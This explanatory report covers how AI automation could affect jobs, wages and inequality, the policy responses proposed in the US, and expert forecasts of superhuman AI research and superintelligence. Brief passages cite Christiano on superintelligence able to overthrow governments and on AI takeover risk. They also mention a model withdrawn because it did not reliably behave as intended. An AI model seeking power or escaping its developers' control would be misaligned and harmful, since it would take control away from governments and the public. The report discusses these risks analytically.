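RAND describes these as extreme cases. Whether people find new jobs changes revenue by 2.3 points, while the price of AI changes it by 0.3 points. In the worst case, revenue from labour and business taxes would fall by nearly a tenth, just as more people needed benefits. RAND also warns that AI could displace 10 to 15% of working hours over 15 years. That is at most 1% a year. In the flow model, this rate would leave about 2% of workers unemployed if f stayed at 0.5.

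The effect on demand is more speculative. If $100 of income moves from workers who spend $95 of it to owners who spend $60, consumer spending falls by $35. Total demand may not fall, because the owners may invest the rest in data centres. Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's both assume that the economy can sell whatever it produces, so neither can be used to tell whether automation would cause a slump.

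Both models' assumptions lead to greater inequality. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In Restrepo's model, most income eventually goes to the owners of compute. If everyone owned some compute, inequality would grow much less.

Only part of the argument that workers would lose bargaining power follows from Restrepo's model. His limit on wages implies that no union could win its members more than it would cost to replace them with compute. The political effects are harder to predict. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI economy "we would not be missed." Strikes would then have little force. It is plausible that governments would also have less reason to listen to workers, but this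 lies outside his model.

### Could the responses act in time?

Governments and AI companies have proposed many responses. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes the main bills in the US Congress. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (2026) and a framework from Anthropic (2026) set out broader plans.

| Who proposed it | What it would do |
|---|---|
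| Senator Wyden | Pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks instead of up to 26 once unemployment reaches 8.5% |
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax AI companies by tokens (the fragments of text their models process), at a rate that rises with unemployment, to fund jobs |
| Senator Kelly | Tax digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, partly to retrain displaced workers |
| Senators Warner and Hawley | Make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI |
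| OpenAI | Create a public wealth fund, shift taxes towards capital, and expand support automatically when disruption passes set thresholds |
| Anthropic | Start wage insurance and capital accounts now, and manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reaches about 10% |

None of the bills looks close to passing. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language report relaying the New York Times, said in October that they had stalled and that most Republicans preferred to leave AI alone.

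Unemployment benefits can be the fastest response because the programme already exists. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5%, AI begins to displace 10% of workers a year, and f is 0.5. Unemployment would reach Wyden's threshold in five to six months. But 61% of displaced workers would still be out of work after 52 weeks, when their benefits ended. Payments could also arrive late. Anthropic notes that many states still use old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic.

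Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If a worker earned $50,000 in her old job and earns $35,000 in her new one, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $7,500 a year. Anthropic cites an American study in which such a scheme raised employment enough to pay for itself, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance could help quickly once a law was in place, but only if employers were hiring.

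A tax on AI could raise money or slow automation, depending on its design. Brookings, a research organisation, argues that governments should tax AI services when consumers buy them, because taxing the underlying capital would discourage investment. Beraja and Zorzi's tax, by contrast, works by discouraging firms from automating. A token tax that only consumers paid would therefore do little to protect workers from displacement, though it could help fund their support. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the revenue from Casar's bill would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Building projects take time to start, so this spending might not create jobs quickly.

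Shared ownership of capital is the slowest response, but it is best suited to a permanent fall in wages. Paying each person $10,000 a year from a 4% return requires a fund of $250,000 per person. If a government contributed $5,000 per person each year and the fund earned 5%, it would reach that size in about 26 years. Anthropic acknowledges that its proposed capital accounts would not cushion displacement in the near term. A fund that held shares in AI companies could grow faster if those companies captured most of the gains, but competition might pass the gains to customers instead.

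Basic income could reach people sooner because a government can pay it from current taxes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested financing it by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

Slower deployment lowers s directly. Halving displacement from 10% to 5% a year cuts the unemployed share in the flow model from 17% to 9%. Anthropic says that at around 10% unemployment it would support rules and incentives that manage the pace, as long as they applied to every company. In the example above, unemployment would reach 10% after about eight months, and Congress might not have written the rules by then. It would be safer to pass them in advance, with a trigger based on earlier signs such as layoffs or falling wages. The reporting that Warner and Hawley propose would help detect such signs.

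Delaying automation also reduces output. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government holds back automation from year 14 to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The lost output is small at first but eventually grows to almost everything the economy could have produced. This result supports slowing automation for a while, but not blocking it permanently.

AI companies also have a commercial interest in which responses governments choose. Fortune (2026) noted that many readers of OpenAI's proposals wondered how far to trust its motives. Anthropic's condition that every company must slow down is sensible, since customers could otherwise switch to a rival, but it also lets Anthropic carry on as before until governments act.

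### The case for rising wages

Many economists expect human work to stay valuable because AI makes other things cheap. Suppose AI does half the work in each legal case, fees fall, and clients bring three times as many cases. Lawyers then work 50% more hours in total. Higher real incomes can also increase demand for human work in other fields, since people who spend less on software and legal advice can spend more on care, teaching or restaurants.

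In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise indefinitely because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, as long as enough complex tasks remain for people and investment keeps up. People may also insist on human judges, priests or lawmakers even when machines could do the work. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing after full automation became possible, although Korinek and Suh doubt that people would keep choosing human judges if AI were clearly fairer.

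As AI improves and does more of the work in each legal case, demand must grow more to keep lawyers' hours unchanged. Demand must double if AI does half the work, and grow tenfold if it does 90%. Demand might grow tenfold over 40 years, as people found new uses for cheap legal advice, but it is much less likely to do so in five.

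## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and economists

Whether people have five years or 40 to adjust depends on how soon AI can do most of their work. Published forecasts of when this will happen run from 2027 to the next century, and much of that spread comes from people forecasting different things. Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements, but many forecasters now have a track record that can be checked.

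### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The fastest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's dates for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

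All the forecasters in the group now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland saying that his median date for a superhuman AI researcher (the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of arriving) moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group estimates from METR's findings that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the model used by Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

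| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI is good enough at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
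| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' productivity, when forecasting the automation of coding. They subtract one from the uplift and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive and the remainder, 0.5, doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

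The full model gives the earliest date partly because, unlike most of the other methods, it includes AI speeding up its own development. It gives later dates when the group also requires the model to show a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them rely on data from one company, Anthropic, over a short period. If Anthropic's staff overstate their uplift from AI and the company's index exaggerates recent progress, several of the dates will be wrong at once. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

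The last method also treats an uncertain measurement as if it were exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speedup this large, and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. The chance then rises to 29%, or to 68% if the findings are 50 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues suspect that their model was wrong, which is a good reason to disregard the 4% and a reason to put less trust in the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model.

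### Christiano's estimate

In an interview on 16 November, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to run AI safety at the US government's main AI agency. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

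Paul Christiano gave two reasons for becoming more worried, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. They were METR's evidence that progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and scarce compute, and AI's success at research problems in mathematics and computer science. In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

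Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but points out that it attracts far more money and attention. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

His one-in-three figure doesn't come from a model. In the lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that there is no quantitative model of the risk of an AI takeover, that there is no set of similar past events to consult, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion." The same applies to his estimate for superintelligence. Such a large change in his forecast is still informative given his experience, but METR's assessment also led the AI Futures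 Project to change its forecast, so the two forecasts don't independently confirm each other.

### Different beliefs about the same event

Forecasters who discuss the same milestone still disagree, though less than one might expect. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is more sceptical about the feedback loop. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought that even 20% was high enough to require serious planning.

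thezvi thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks many people reacted too strongly to METR, partly because they had ignored earlier evidence from the companies.

Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he agrees with sceptics about what AI can do in an office today. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. He thinks research has to fix this weakness before AI can replace most office workers.

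Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a forecaster can take an intelligence explosion before 2029 seriously and still expect people to have work for another decade. He also made two easily checked predictions for 2027: AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and to control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

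### Different questions

Experts' forecasts of automation depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group the same about every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what firms would adopt.

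The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when full automation would come. The survey also predates coding agents, so its dates are a poor guide to what the same researchers would predict now.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a well-known question on when the first general AI system will arrive. Between early 2022 and 2024, the forecasters' median date moved about two decades earlier. To count, the system must pass a long conversation test and also assemble a model car from its instructions. A company could have AI that did all its research and most office work while the question stayed open because robots were still clumsy.

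The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that forecasts AI's abilities and economic effects. In the panel's first results, published in 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That would be fast adoption by historical standards, though assisting with work falls far short of replacing workers.

The table puts these forecasts side by side.

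| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than the best human research team | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three by November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
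| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines able to do every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

### Growth and employment

Economists' forecasts look slower still, partly because they measure output rather than ability. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He took estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4%.

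Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, forecast in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. Its economists expected AI to take over a much larger share of work than Daron Acemoglu did in his lower forecast. Neither forecast includes AI that speeds up its own development. Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of 15% if half of all tasks became worth automating and each cost 30% less, so his low figure depends mainly on how small a share of work he expected AI to take over.

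Forecasts for jobs have been similarly modest. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7% of American workers. Spread over ten years, that is less than 1% a year.

These forecasts and the AI Futures Project's could both be right about the next two years. A superhuman AI researcher that appeared in December 2027 would barely affect output in 2028, because firms would still have to buy and adopt whatever it invented. By 2035, both could be right only if firms, regulators or a shortage of chips kept very capable AI out of most workplaces. So for the next few years, laboratory and economic forecasts differ mostly in which milestones they predict. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

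### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI's test scores have often been too low. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that in a year the best AI system would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

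Specialists who follow AI closely have recently made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of the speedup in 2026 was well below METR's estimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another underestimate. The earlier expectation was that AI could manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check. The figure now seems to be about 20 times.

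Forecasts of how AI would change work have tended to be too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many have trouble hiring enough. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judged the prediction clearly wrong and suggested Amodei had overestimated how fast the tools would spread.

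These examples may not be representative, because people remember spectacular mistakes better than ordinary successes. Still, the errors are consistent with a gap between capability and adoption, since a hospital's staffing depends on much more than what a model can do.

The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which they considered the most likely year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while the revenue of leading AI companies had reached 80%. Revenue has since passed the prediction.

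The group's dates have also moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
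- In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, and in November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved about three years earlier.

Revisions this large show that the dates rest on little evidence. In 2025, the group had moved its dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. In November, it moved them earlier because METR found more of that speedup. Another change to the estimated speedup could move the dates by years again.

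Naam thinks the latest move was a mistake. Influential forecasts imply that in 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. But Naam calculates that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Redwood Research also finds that AI can complete only shorter tasks in companies' internal work than in METR's tests, but it estimates that the difference is only a factor of two or three and doesn't think it is growing quickly.

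Some forecasts are too vague to score. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would count as success before assessing the prediction, which it considered unlikely to come true.

One outcome isn't enough to judge even a precise forecast. In *AI #194*, thezvi points out that events predicted by a well-calibrated forecaster should happen after the forecaster's median date half the time. If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that would count mildly against people who gave it a 60% chance and more heavily against anyone who had treated it as certain.

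### What happens if developers slow down

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, as does Christiano in his one-in-three estimate. If a slowdown is likely, the probabilities should be lower. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028 reduces the overall chance of arrival in 2027 to 42%.

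The forecasters want developers to slow down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that China could otherwise steal a very capable system during the intelligence explosion, and American companies would then feel unable to stop even if their own models were going wrong.

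Companies have taken some steps toward slower AI development, though none of these yet commits a company to a slower pace. Amodei followed his September call for slower development with a second essay, which set out what AI laws should include and what Anthropic had already done on its own. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested that it could help the industry control the pace of progress. OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. thezvi also reports, in *AI #188*, that a White House accord, which the signatories called "morally binding", allowed the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards.

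OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because the model didn't reliably behave as intended. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so customers waited only a couple of months longer. Such a delay slows adoption more than research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. OpenAI's pauses in training affected research more directly, but they were temporary and other companies could carry on. To move the fast forecasts by years, the leading companies would have to limit training or research together, and for much longer than any has so far.
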